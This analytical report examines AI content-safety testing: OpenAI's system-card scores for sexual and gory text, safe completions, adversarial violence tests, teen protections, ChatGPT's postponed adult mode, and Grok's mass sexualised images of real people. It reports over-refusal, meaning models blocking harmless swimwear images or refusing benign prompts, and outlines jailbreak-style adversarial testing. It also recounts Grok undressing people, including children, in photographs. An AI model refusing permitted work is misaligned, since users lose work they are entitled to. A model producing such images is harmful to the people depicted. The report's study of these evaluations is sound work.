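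These posts are anecdotal evidence of over-refusal. The writers chose to complain, and people whose requests went through had no reason to post. The writers don't show their full prompts or say how many requests they made and how many failed. Several of them earn money from this kind of picture, so they have reason to notice when the filters change, but they would also benefit from looser filters. Still, several people describe the same problem, and swimwear in a catalogue is not sexually explicit under any ordinary reading of Google's policy.

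Some of the blocks may have been correct. The first complaint is about the status "IMAGE_SAFETY", which Google returns when a filter blocks the finished picture, so the user never sees it. If a modest prompt produced a far more revealing picture, as sometimes happened with DALL·E 3, the filter was right to block it and the problem was with the model. Other users suspect that words such as "bikini" cause the block, which would mean the prompt filter is responsible.

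Google's model cards can't settle the matter. The index still dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro Image to November 20, 2025, two months before the January 20 change that the first writer describes. A model card normally describes a model at launch, so it can miss later changes to the company's filters. The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image came out five weeks after the change, but it has no over-refusal score.

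Developers could test the complaint themselves with about 140 swimwear prompts, run before and after the filter is made stricter. If the share of blocked catalogue pictures rose from 5% to 15%, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The codes would show whether the filter for sexual content was responsible and whether it had blocked the prompt or the image. Running the same prompts with winter coats in place of swimwear would show whether the clothing caused the blocking.

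## From GPT-5 to GPT-6: tests of written sexual and violent content

Chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 read images as well as text, but they mostly produce text, which can break a content policy as easily as an image can. OpenAI has published scores for sexual and gory text for many more models than it has for images or video, so readers can see how the text scores change from one release to the next.

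In the basic test, OpenAI gives the model a conversation that ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply. An automatic grader judges the reply. The score is again called not_unsafe, and here it means the share of replies that pass.

### Why OpenAI retired its standard test

OpenAI used to run this test on what it called its standard set of forbidden requests. By August 2025, its recent models passed almost every case. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the set as "relatively saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to reveal small changes in safety. OpenAI announced that it would soon stop publishing the results.

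In another test in the same card, OpenAI took examples from its refusal tests and added a known method of getting round a model's refusals. Scores on sexual prompts were still near the maximum, at 0.995 for GPT-5's reasoning version and 0.991 for o3, the model it replaced. A tester using a separate sample for each model would need about 6,800 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Detecting a fall from 0.867 to 0.703, which OpenAI reported for gore in 2026, would take about 95 per model.

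A test on which models already score near the maximum can still detect a sudden, large drop in performance, but it can't show whether a model has become somewhat better or worse at handling difficult requests.

### Hard cases from real conversations

The replacement, which OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks, consists of conversations that resemble difficult examples from real use. They are in several languages, and most have several rounds of messages and replies. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so low scores are partly due to the design.

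Choosing cases this way can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each fail in one conversation in 1,000, but in different ones. A test made only of the first model's failures would give the first model a score of 0 and the second a score close to 1, although they are equally safe. OpenAI's set is surely less extreme, but it should tend to favour new models over the ones whose failures went into it. When a new model scores lower, the selection of cases therefore probably isn't the reason.

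OpenAI runs the benchmark on the model alone, without the outside filters that operate in ChatGPT. The Sora 2 test, by contrast, scored only the filters. A failure on this benchmark means the model wrote something the policy forbids, even if a filter would have stopped it from reaching the user.

Like OpenAI's image scores, these scores don't reflect severity. GPT-5's faster version did significantly worse than GPT-4o in a category called "sexual/exploitative", but OpenAI's researchers read the failing replies and judged that the policy violations were minor.

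The sexual and gore tests also grade a single reply to a fixed conversation. For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also has tests in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's replies and a grader checks them all. OpenAI describes no such test for sexual content or gore, although a long role-play could gradually drift into forbidden material.

### The fall in the gore score

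OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) renamed the "violence" category "gore" without changing the test. The gore policy prohibits graphic or gratuitously gory content, but not violent role-play or violent thoughts. Help with committing violence falls under a separate category, "violent illicit behavior" (called violent wrongdoing below). A model could therefore describe wounds too graphically but still reliably refuse to help anyone commit violence.

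The table combines the May card with two later OpenAI documents, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from July and an August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026). Instant models answer quickly, with little or no reasoning first. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

| Card | Model | Sexual | Gore | Violent wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
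| May | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.925 |
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.806* | 0.703* | 0.934 |
| July | GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.944 | 0.800 | 0.940 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.948 | 0.708 | 0.934 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.966 | 0.600 | 0.952 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.944 | 0.585 | 0.940 |
| August | GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.901 |
| August | GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.836 | 0.604 | 0.913 |
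| August | GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.989 | 0.797 | 0.959 |
| August | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.970 | 0.827 | 0.967 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.914 | 0.765 | 0.959 |
| August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.974 | 0.865 | 0.957 |

OpenAI added the asterisks to mark a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous model of this type, according to McNemar's test. OpenAI later used the same test for Images 2.5.

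OpenAI does not give the number of gore cases, but 128 is the smallest number that fits all four gore scores in the May card, which also covers two older models. If there were 128 cases, GPT-5.3 Instant failed 17 and GPT-5.5 Instant failed 38. The fall in the score is very unlikely to be due to chance, because even if the two models had no failures in common, equally safe models would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

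OpenAI reports the fall but does not explain its cause. It says an additional safeguard outside the model is meant to keep graphic erotica from reaching users. For gore, it mentions extra protection only for users it believes may be under 18, so adults may see more of the gory replies that fail the test than of the sexual ones.

An unintended side effect of training seems a more likely cause than a deliberate decision by OpenAI to let the model write more freely, as it had done with images in 2025. The grader applies OpenAI's policy, so if the company had relaxed the policy and updated the grader to match, the score should have risen. The gore score also recovered to 0.797 with the May update and 0.827 with the June one, which suggests that OpenAI regarded the original behaviour as a fault.

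In the July card, all three GPT-5.6 models scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking on gore, and Luna failed more than 40% of the cases. Their scores for sexual content were the same or slightly better, and those for violent wrongdoing barely changed. OpenAI again noted that gore was an exception without explaining why.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, doesn't object to gore that a user wants, but treats the gore score as a "canary" because if OpenAI can't control gore, something else may be going wrong. The steady scores for violent wrongdoing are somewhat reassuring on that point. Still, the unexplained fall in the gore scores of four models across two cards suggests that OpenAI's training can weaken one rule without weakening related ones.

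### Why the same model has two scores

The August document gives GPT-5.5 Instant a gore score of 0.604, which is 0.10 lower than in May. GPT-5.3 Instant's gore score also fell, from 0.867 to 0.812, while both models' scores for sexual content rose by about 0.03. OpenAI warns that its graders, test cases and policies change, and that comparison scores come from the latest version of each model.

As with Images 2.0, scores from different cards can't be compared directly. Luna scored 0.585 in July and 0.865 in August, but the August score is for a new version of Luna, and OpenAI ran the August tests at the lowest reasoning setting used in ChatGPT. No model in the table has a score in both cards, so there is no way to tell how much of the change came from the test.

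GPT-5.5 Instant scored worse than GPT-5.3 Instant on gore in two runs of the test, by 16 points in the May card and 21 points in the August card.

In the August results, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant on both sexual content and gore. It failed 8.6% of sexual cases, compared with 3.0% for the older model. OpenAI also names gore as an exception for Luna, but the newer model scored higher in that comparison.

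A score can also go out of date within weeks. OpenAI first updated GPT-5.5 Instant in the month of its release and was replacing it by August. Between May 4 and November 17, 2026, OpenAI published at least seven cards or updates for its chat models. In October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated the tests covering difficult prompts, under-18 users and images. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

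### From hard cases to ordinary use

OpenAI developed a separate method, which it calls deployment simulation, to estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol's gore score of 0.708 does not measure that, so it does not imply a 29% violation rate, either across all conversations or in those about violence. For the simulation, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who allow it to use their data to improve models. It removed the last reply in each, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and used an automatic grader to look for violations.

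Forbidden sexual content was forecast to appear in 0.07% of replies, up from 0.05% in the same simulation with GPT-5.5. On the difficult cases, Sol's failure rate for sexual content was 5.2%, about 75 times the forecast rate.

The two methods also show changes in opposite directions for sexual content. Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on the difficult cases (0.948 against 0.944), but broke the rule 40% more often in the simulation. Both results could be right, because a model may improve on the difficult cases that OpenAI collected and still add an explicit sentence slightly more often when a user asks for a love story. The score for gore fell sharply on the benchmark, but gore was not among the categories with a significant change in the simulation.

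The 40% increase is uncertain. OpenAI used a looser threshold than usual, counting a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of categories. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, the forecasts typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare violations.

The simulation is also limited because it replaces only the last reply. GPT-5.5 wrote the earlier ones, so the forecast leaves out any effect Sol's replies would have had on the course of the conversation. OpenAI also excluded conversations that contained images.

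Even so, the forecast estimates how often forbidden replies occur in ordinary use, which no benchmark of difficult prompts can do. It implies that about 700 of every million replies would contain forbidden sexual content, up from 500, before any outside filter acts. OpenAI considered the absolute rate low enough to release the model. The blogger thezvi welcomed the greater attention to real traffic, arguing that it matters little whether a determined user can extract a bad reply if such replies are rare in practice. That argument is stronger for a gory story than for help with an attack, where one reply may be enough to cause harm.

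### Safe completions and unnecessary refusals

Developers traditionally trained chat models to help fully with prompts the policy allowed and to refuse the rest outright. According to OpenAI, this works for plainly malicious requests but is brittle when the user's purpose is unclear. With GPT-5, the company switched to safe completions, an approach it later used in the thinking mode of Images 2.0. The model is trained to be as helpful as it can while keeping its own reply within the policy. If a novelist asks for a torture scene, for example, such a model might describe the fear and the aftermath but leave out the wounds.

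OpenAI found that safe completions made failures less common and less severe, and made the models more helpful overall. Safe completions also require the grader to judge the reply itself, because a test that counted refusals would mark the novelist's scene as a failure even if it contained nothing forbidden.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) calls its main score the "safe completion rate". It is defined much like not_unsafe but also covers actions, because the model can now operate other software for a user. A response that only refuses the request presumably still passes.

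OpenAI reports that Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that gore was the only category in which Astra's score was not close to the maximum. Its author suspects that much of the gore in the failing replies is harmless. If so, the grader or the policy may be stricter than necessary, but confirming that would require reading those replies. Scores in the other categories are now too close to the maximum to show much improvement, the same problem that led OpenAI to abandon its standard test set a year earlier.

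The card also compares safety with over-refusal, which the May, July and August documents did not do for sexual or gory text. OpenAI describes Astra as a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, meaning it handled harmful requests more safely and was more helpful with legitimate ones. It was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental warnings.

An overall improvement can hide a worse result in one subject. In biology, where OpenAI published both scores, GPT-6 Sol gave safe replies to 99.8% of the most dangerous prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also wrongly refused 3.6% of harmless prompts, up from 1.1%. OpenAI still describes all the GPT-6 models as Pareto improvements overall. A higher score on gore could likewise come partly from refusing war fiction or questions about surgery, and OpenAI's summary does not discuss gore separately. OpenAI acknowledges that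 some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores against adversarial users may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

### Violent requests from adversarial users

For Astra, OpenAI also built a fixed set of adversarial prompts, including some that seek help with violence. It had other AI models write prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. The scores below are the percentages of attacks in which the model gave no unsafe help.

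| Severity | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate violence | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Severe violence | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |

A year earlier, GPT-5's reasoning version had scored 99.9% on prompts about violence in the GPT-5 card's adversarial test. The difference in scores mostly reflects the effort that went into the attacks, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was far less safe. The earlier test used known methods, whereas the attackers in the later test looked for whatever worked against the older models.

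For the same reason, the table exaggerates Astra's advantage. The LessWrong commentary calls the comparison "sort of cheating", because the prompts targeted the older models while Astra got to "move last". As a precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce Astra's training data. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that could adapt during a conversation.

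Another test uses conversations about violence in which a harmful purpose becomes clear only when the messages are read together. These conversations are closer to how a person planning an attack might write, and the test measures something very different from the gore score, which covers only how graphic the text is. OpenAI reports significant gains for Astra on this test.

### Requests that include an image

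OpenAI also tests requests that combine an image with text. A user might upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for a sexual story about the person in it. As with image edits, the words alone may not show that the request breaks the rules. The grader judges the written reply.

The categories are hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. In the May, July and August documents, every model scored at least 0.984 for erotic content, and several scored 0.999 or 1.000. This test is about as saturated as the one OpenAI retired, so differences between most of these models mean little. OpenAI still found a significant improvement on erotic content for the September release of GPT-6 Sol and Luna. If the older models still failed about 1.4% of the cases, as in July, OpenAI would have needed at least 430 cases for McNemar's test to show any significant improvement, far more than the gore test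 seems to contain.

High scores also depend on the difficulty of the cases. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.993 for self-harm requests with images in May, but 0.871 in August. OpenAI does not explain the drop, but harder cases or a stricter grader could have caused it. A similar revision to the tests for erotic content might lower those scores too.

None of the four categories covers gore, so these results don't show how the model responds when a user uploads a photograph of an injured person and asks for a lurid description of the wounds. The deployment simulation doesn't show this either, because it left out conversations with images. OpenAI therefore publishes much less about violent replies to images than to text.

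### Tests for users under 18

When OpenAI released Sora 2, it described tighter limits for teenagers but published no score for them. In August 2026 it began publishing separate tests of text replies to teenagers. These tests apply stricter rules than the adult tests, so a reply that is acceptable for an adult may fail.

| Model | Sexual content, under 18 | Gore, under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.888 | 0.789 |
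| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.958 | 0.865 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.962 | 0.832 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.971 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.984 | 0.867 |

Gore is again the weaker category. Sol failed about one in eight of the difficult gore cases and one in 34 of the sexual ones. OpenAI lists sexual content among the areas where the GPT-5.6 models improved, but found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. The rise in the sexual content score from 0.962 to 0.971 is therefore weak evidence of progress.

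Sol scored higher in the teenage test than in the general test, where it scored 0.914 for sexual content and 0.765 for gore. That could mean the extra training for younger users works, or that the teenage cases are easier. OpenAI could find out which by running the teenage cases with the protections switched off.

OpenAI built the teenage rules into Astra's later training rather than relying on additional safety data. It reports better results for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including sexual content and gore. GPT-6 Sol also improved on its predecessor in all six, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but self-harm.

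OpenAI ran Astra's tests with the under-18 protections in place. In ChatGPT, those protections apply when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18, so a teenager whom the system takes for an adult gets the adult rules. If the system misjudged one teenager in ten this way, those teenagers would be without the under-18 protections even if Astra scored perfectly on these tests. The error rate of the age prediction would matter more if OpenAI relaxed its rule against erotica for adults, because the two sets of rules would then differ more.

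## ChatGPT's postponed adult mode: changing the rule that the tests enforce

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would let verified adults have erotic conversations, a feature that became known as adult mode. OpenAI planned to launch it that December, but delayed it twice and then postponed it indefinitely. The launch would have made many replies that fail the company's tests for sexual content acceptable for adults, so OpenAI would have had to rewrite the tests along with its rule against erotica.

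### The rule on erotica and gore

The rule appears in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave. The version dated October 27, 2025 bans sexual content involving minors in all circumstances. It classes erotica and gore as "sensitive content". The model should not generate erotica, extreme gore, or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, except in contexts where they are appropriate, such as scientific, historical, news or artistic ones.

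The rule applies to sound as well as to text and images, and mentions "erotic or violent visceral noises".

A separate exception lets a model translate, summarise or correct an explicit passage that the user supplies, provided it adds nothing explicit. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so the extra risk is minimal. A test that counted every explicit sentence as a violation would therefore wrongly fail a faithful translation.

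The exception for art is harder to apply. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The approved reply has plenty of sexual tension but no explicit detail, and an explicit version is a violation. A short story is surely artistic, so "artistic" must mean something narrower than fiction. The Spec also states, in its section on supplied text, that the policy on sensitive content has no "good cause" exception, which is hard to reconcile with a list of exceptions. Two careful graders could therefore disagree about whether to allow an explicit scene in a serious novel.

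The wording has also changed. Under the May 2024 version, models were supposed to avoid anything unsuitable for a professional setting, which could include slurs and unsolicited profanity as well as erotica and extreme gore, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*. The February 2025 version, quoted on Slashdot, had an exception for "creative" contexts, which the October text changed to "artistic" ones. If OpenAI's graders follow the Spec closely, that change could affect how they label some fiction.

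OpenAI could introduce an adult mode without changing the ban on sexual content involving minors, because that ban and the rule on erotica and gore have different levels of authority. The ban is a "Root" rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) explain that nothing in a conversation can override Root rules, the highest level since September 2025. The rule on erotica and gore is one level down, at "System", so OpenAI could relax it through the standing instructions it gives a model, but outside developers and users could not.

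OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the old in practice, with the levels of authority fundamentally unchanged.

### From announcement to postponement

OpenAI had considered a change since at least May 2024. In the October 2025 Spec, it said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring how to allow both erotica and gore in age-appropriate contexts. Altman's narrower plan covered only text erotica, according to Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and sora video app in major pivot*, so the limits on explicit images, audio and video would have stayed.

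The launch slipped from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In January, members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being warned that erotic chats could lead to unhealthy dependence, and one described the risk as a "sexy suicide coach", according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ After Adviser Warnings and Age-Check Failures*. The council includes experts in psychology and neuroscience, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report.

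By March 26, 2026, OpenAI had no launch date for adult mode. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, and Particle.news reported that it still intended to offer the option once its safeguards improved. The Next Web (2026) described the feature as abandoned after objections from staff, advisers and investors, which may be too strong. On September 6, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, reported that there was still no date and that the existing restrictions remained in force.

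### Should adults be able to turn the rule off?

Altman defended the plan with the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". A love scene between two invented adults has no victim, and most writing of this kind is legal in the United States. Sex is also an ordinary subject of adult fiction. A novelist who receives a toned-down scene doesn't have the one they asked for, and has to go elsewhere or write around what is missing. When OpenAI revised the Spec in February 2025, it said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that people should be able to create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". A ban that treats a 40-year-old novelist like a 14-year-old is arguably an arbitrary restriction.

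Some users think the models are stricter than the written policy. *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, calls for an age-verified mode and asks what OpenAI counts as erotica. The post reports that GPT-5's answers ruled out explicit content permanently, despite Altman's announcement. A model's answer about its developer's plans is poor evidence of them, but the question about the definition is fair because the Spec's exception for art is unclear.

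OpenAI also had a commercial reason to launch the feature. O'Brien (2025, *Dating chatbot expert*) quotes an expert on dating chatbots who said that subscriptions were not earning much and that erotic content would "bring them quick money". This doesn't refute the argument from autonomy, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence about the risks before trusting the company's judgement.

The most obvious of those risks is exposure of minors. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Rapid Assessment Report* (2024) objected as soon as OpenAI said it was exploring the idea, and pointed out that the company had recently committed to principles for preventing child sexual abuse. Mistakes about a user's age matter less under the general ban.

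Even perfect age checks would not remove the risk of emotional dependence. A person can confide in ChatGPT about loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and the council warned about the same system also acting as a sexual partner. In the same month as Altman's announcement, OpenAI added a Root rule to the Spec that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. An erotic companion that remembers its user and is always available would constantly risk breaking that rule. TechRadar's *'This was never just about sex'* argues that a "settings toggle" cannot solve this problem.

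The tests in OpenAI's system cards couldn't answer this question either, because they grade sexual content one reply at a time. Every reply in a six-month relationship with ChatGPT could pass while the user gradually stopped seeing friends. OpenAI says it wants to study actual users over time, which is slow but is the right kind of research for this question.

Misuse of a real person's likeness is a smaller risk in a text-only mode than in an image generator such as xAI's, whose permissive settings had already led to sexualised pictures of real people. But a user could still ask for an explicit story about a colleague and send it round the office. At present a filter can block explicit writing without identifying the characters. In adult mode it would have to detect when a name belongs to a real person, and it would not recognise most private individuals' names.

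I find the case for adult fiction convincing in principle.

 Whether a general-purpose chatbot can offer it safely depends largely on how well OpenAI can tell adults from minors.

### How many minors a 12% error rate would admit

OpenAI began rolling out a system that predicts users' ages in January 2026. In internal testing, it misclassified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Particle.news, which also cites reports of roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. If that rate held for all of them, 12 million minors a week would get the adult rules, and even a 1% rate would mean a million.

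Both inputs are uncertain. Particle.news is an aggregator, and its summary doesn't describe the test sample or the ages in it. The ages matter because mistaking 17-year-olds for adults is less worrying than mistaking 13-year-olds. Most of the 12 million would also never ask for erotica. But if the system judges age partly by what people write about, the minors who ask for explicit material may be the ones it most often takes for adults.

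OpenAI could miss fewer minors by treating doubtful cases as minors, but this would wrongly restrict more adults. In a hypothetical group of 100 minors and 900 adults, one setting might miss 12 minors and wrongly restrict 45 adults, while a stricter one might miss 3 and restrict 180. Adults have already complained about such mistakes, and OpenAI lets them correct the error through Persona, an identity-checking company, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely*.

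Requiring an identity check from everyone who wanted adult mode would help more. If 5% of the 12 million could get past that check as well, 600,000 would have access. However, some adults would reasonably refuse to prove their identity in order to read erotica.

Errors in age prediction could also cause more failures than the model itself. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 2.9% of the difficult sexual cases in the under-18 test, which assumes that the protections for minors are on. If the system misclassified 12% of the minors sending such requests as adults, and adult mode granted all their requests, the overall failure rate would be 14.6%, with about four-fifths of the failures coming from age prediction.

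OpenAI has since made the two sets of rules more distinct. In December 2025 it published *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), which says the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026 and began trying to enrol young users automatically. Elgan (2026) writes in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that the new version tightens limits on violence and on explicit or graphic content, and argues that adults deserve the same protection.

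Correctly identifying a teenager helps only if the teen rules work. In October, Common Sense Media found that guardrails in the teen version did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

### One request under different rules

The label given to the story on the train depends on the policy. GZERO Media's *The sexy side of AI* reported that the May 2024 Spec listed a refusal as the correct response and, as the unacceptable one, a story that began with the sexual tension between two characters, Amira and Ryu. The approved response in the October 2025 Spec begins with the same sentence. A grader following the 2024 version would probably fail a suggestive story that a grader following the 2025 version would pass.

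The last two columns of the table are based on a hypothetical adult mode policy that allows explicit stories about fictional adults and keeps stricter rules for teenagers. OpenAI has not published such a policy.

| Reply | May 2024 | October 2025 | Adult mode, adult user | Adult mode, user under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Correct | Safe, but needlessly unhelpful | Over-refusal | Correct |
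| Suggestive story without explicit detail | Probably a violation | Correct | Allowed, but less than the user wanted | Probably a violation |
| Explicit story | Violation | Violation | Allowed | Violation |

For adult users, OpenAI would have to change the label on the explicit story from violating to allowed. It would also have to move the request from the forbidden prompts to the permitted ones, so that a refusal counted as a failure. Each test case would need to specify the user's age group, because the correct reply would depend on it. The labels for explicit images and for sexual content about minors or real people would stay the same, as would those for gore, which Altman's plan did not cover.

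Changing the rule could change the scores a lot. Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 sexual prompts, all forbidden under the current rule. Of these, 680 ask for explicit scenes between invented adults. The model writes 80 of them and refuses 600. The other 320 prompts ask for content that adult mode would still forbid, and the model writes 20 and refuses 300. The tester then grades the same 1,000 replies under each policy, treating every user as an adult.

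| Measure | Current rule | Adult mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating replies | 100 | 20 |
| not_unsafe, all 1,000 prompts | 90% | 98% |
| not_unsafe, forbidden prompts only | 90% | 93.8% |
| not_overrefuse | No permitted prompts | 11.8% |

The model appears much safer under the new policy, even though it has not changed and still produces the same 20 replies that both policies forbid. It also appears far too restrictive, because it refuses 600 of the 680 requests that are now acceptable. Retraining it to grant those requests could reduce unnecessary refusals but make it worse at refusing the 320 requests that are still forbidden.

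Filters would need new labels too. If a filter flags 1,000 explicit replies to adults, and 900 are about invented adults, its precision is 100% under the current rule but 10% under adult mode, because only the other 100 would still break the rule. OpenAI would have to replace a filter that detects explicit writing with one that also recognises real people and characters under 18, which is harder to do accurately.

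If OpenAI launches adult mode, it could keep the old and new scores comparable by grading one set of saved replies under both policies. The difference between the two scores would show how much of any improvement came from the rule change. OpenAI should also publish a separate score for content that both policies forbid, since relaxing the rule on erotica would not change how that content is labeled.

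## Grok on X (2025–2026): sexualised images of real people at scale

OpenAI planned a text-only adult mode, then postponed it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was far more permissive with its chatbot Grok. In August 2025 it launched an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, with a "spicy mode" for sexual content, according to *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’*, a news report on Grok and child safety. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* describes Grok's "sexy" and "unhinged" chat modes and a flirtatious avatar that could strip on command.

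Allowing some sexual images makes the remaining rules harder to enforce. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company that doesn't draw a hard line faces "a more complex problem with more gray areas". Grok's filters have to distinguish real people from invented ones and adults from minors, as would the filters for an adult mode in ChatGPT. Some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated CSAM.

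### One-click editing and the restrictions that followed

Grok is built into X, Musk's social network (formerly Twitter), and can post its pictures there publicly. In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit any image on the platform with Grok in one click. Use of the feature surged on December 29. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that people typed short instructions telling Grok to undress others in photographs, including children, and that some of the edits also showed physical harm.

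Grok generated the first apology because a user asked for one. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official acknowledgement from xAI, X or Musk by January 2. X responded through its safety account the next day. It blamed the users who wrote the prompts and warned that they could lose their accounts or face legal consequences, but announced no change to Grok (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026).

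On January 9 X limited image generation to paying users. Many people reported that free accounts could still generate images, and paying subscribers could still undress real people in photographs. On January 14 X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. This restriction may have applied only where undressing images is illegal, as IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) described it.

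Common Sense Media used teenage accounts to test Grok's mobile app, website and X account until January 22. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable", citing poor age checks and content moderation failures.

In June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may have dated from before the January restrictions, so they are better evidence that xAI failed to remove old images than that Grok was still making new ones. WIRED also tried a few prompts on rival chatbots, too few to estimate a failure rate for any of them. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked the prompts, while Google's Gemini refused one and generated an image for another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok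 Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

xAI released a new image model with more precise photo editing in August, as iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) reported. In November SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now xAI's owner, reportedly cut about 60 staff who worked on Grok Imagine and kept a small group to run it (TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*). The tool remained open to users.

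### How researchers reached three million

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a group that campaigns against online abuse, is the best-known measurement of the surge. It estimates how many sexualised images Grok made and posted to X in the 11 days from December 29 to January 8. CCDH put Grok's total output on X in that period at 4.6 million images and sampled 20,000 of them at random.

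CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and met at least one of these conditions:

- It showed a person in a sexual position, angle or situation.
- It showed a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.
- It showed sexual fluids.

The researchers used an AI tool to apply this definition to the sample. To find images of children, they used an AI-assisted process and checked the images by hand, keeping only those in which the person was clearly under 18. They then multiplied each share by the total number of images. The last column of the table gives the 95% range due to sampling alone, calculated here from the published counts.

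| | Images in sample | Share | Estimated total | Range from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualised images of likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

Each image in the sample represents about 231 images on X. Taking 65% of 4.6 million gives slightly less than the published total, so CCDH evidently used an unrounded figure of about 4.62 million.

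CCDH's rate of 190 sexualised images a minute is correct, since 3,002,712 images over eleven days (15,840 minutes) is 189.6 a minute. The estimate for children works out at one image every 41 seconds.

### How far to trust the estimate

With 20,000 images, sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points either way for the main estimate, or 30,000 images. Mistakes by the AI tool could matter about ten times as much. CCDH reports that the tool had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

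**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

A tool that flags too many images can have the same F1 score as one that flags too few. The true number of sexualised images is the number flagged, multiplied by precision and divided by recall, so the result depends on which kind of error the tool makes more often.

| Precision | Recall | F1 | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 100% | 95% | 2.7 million |
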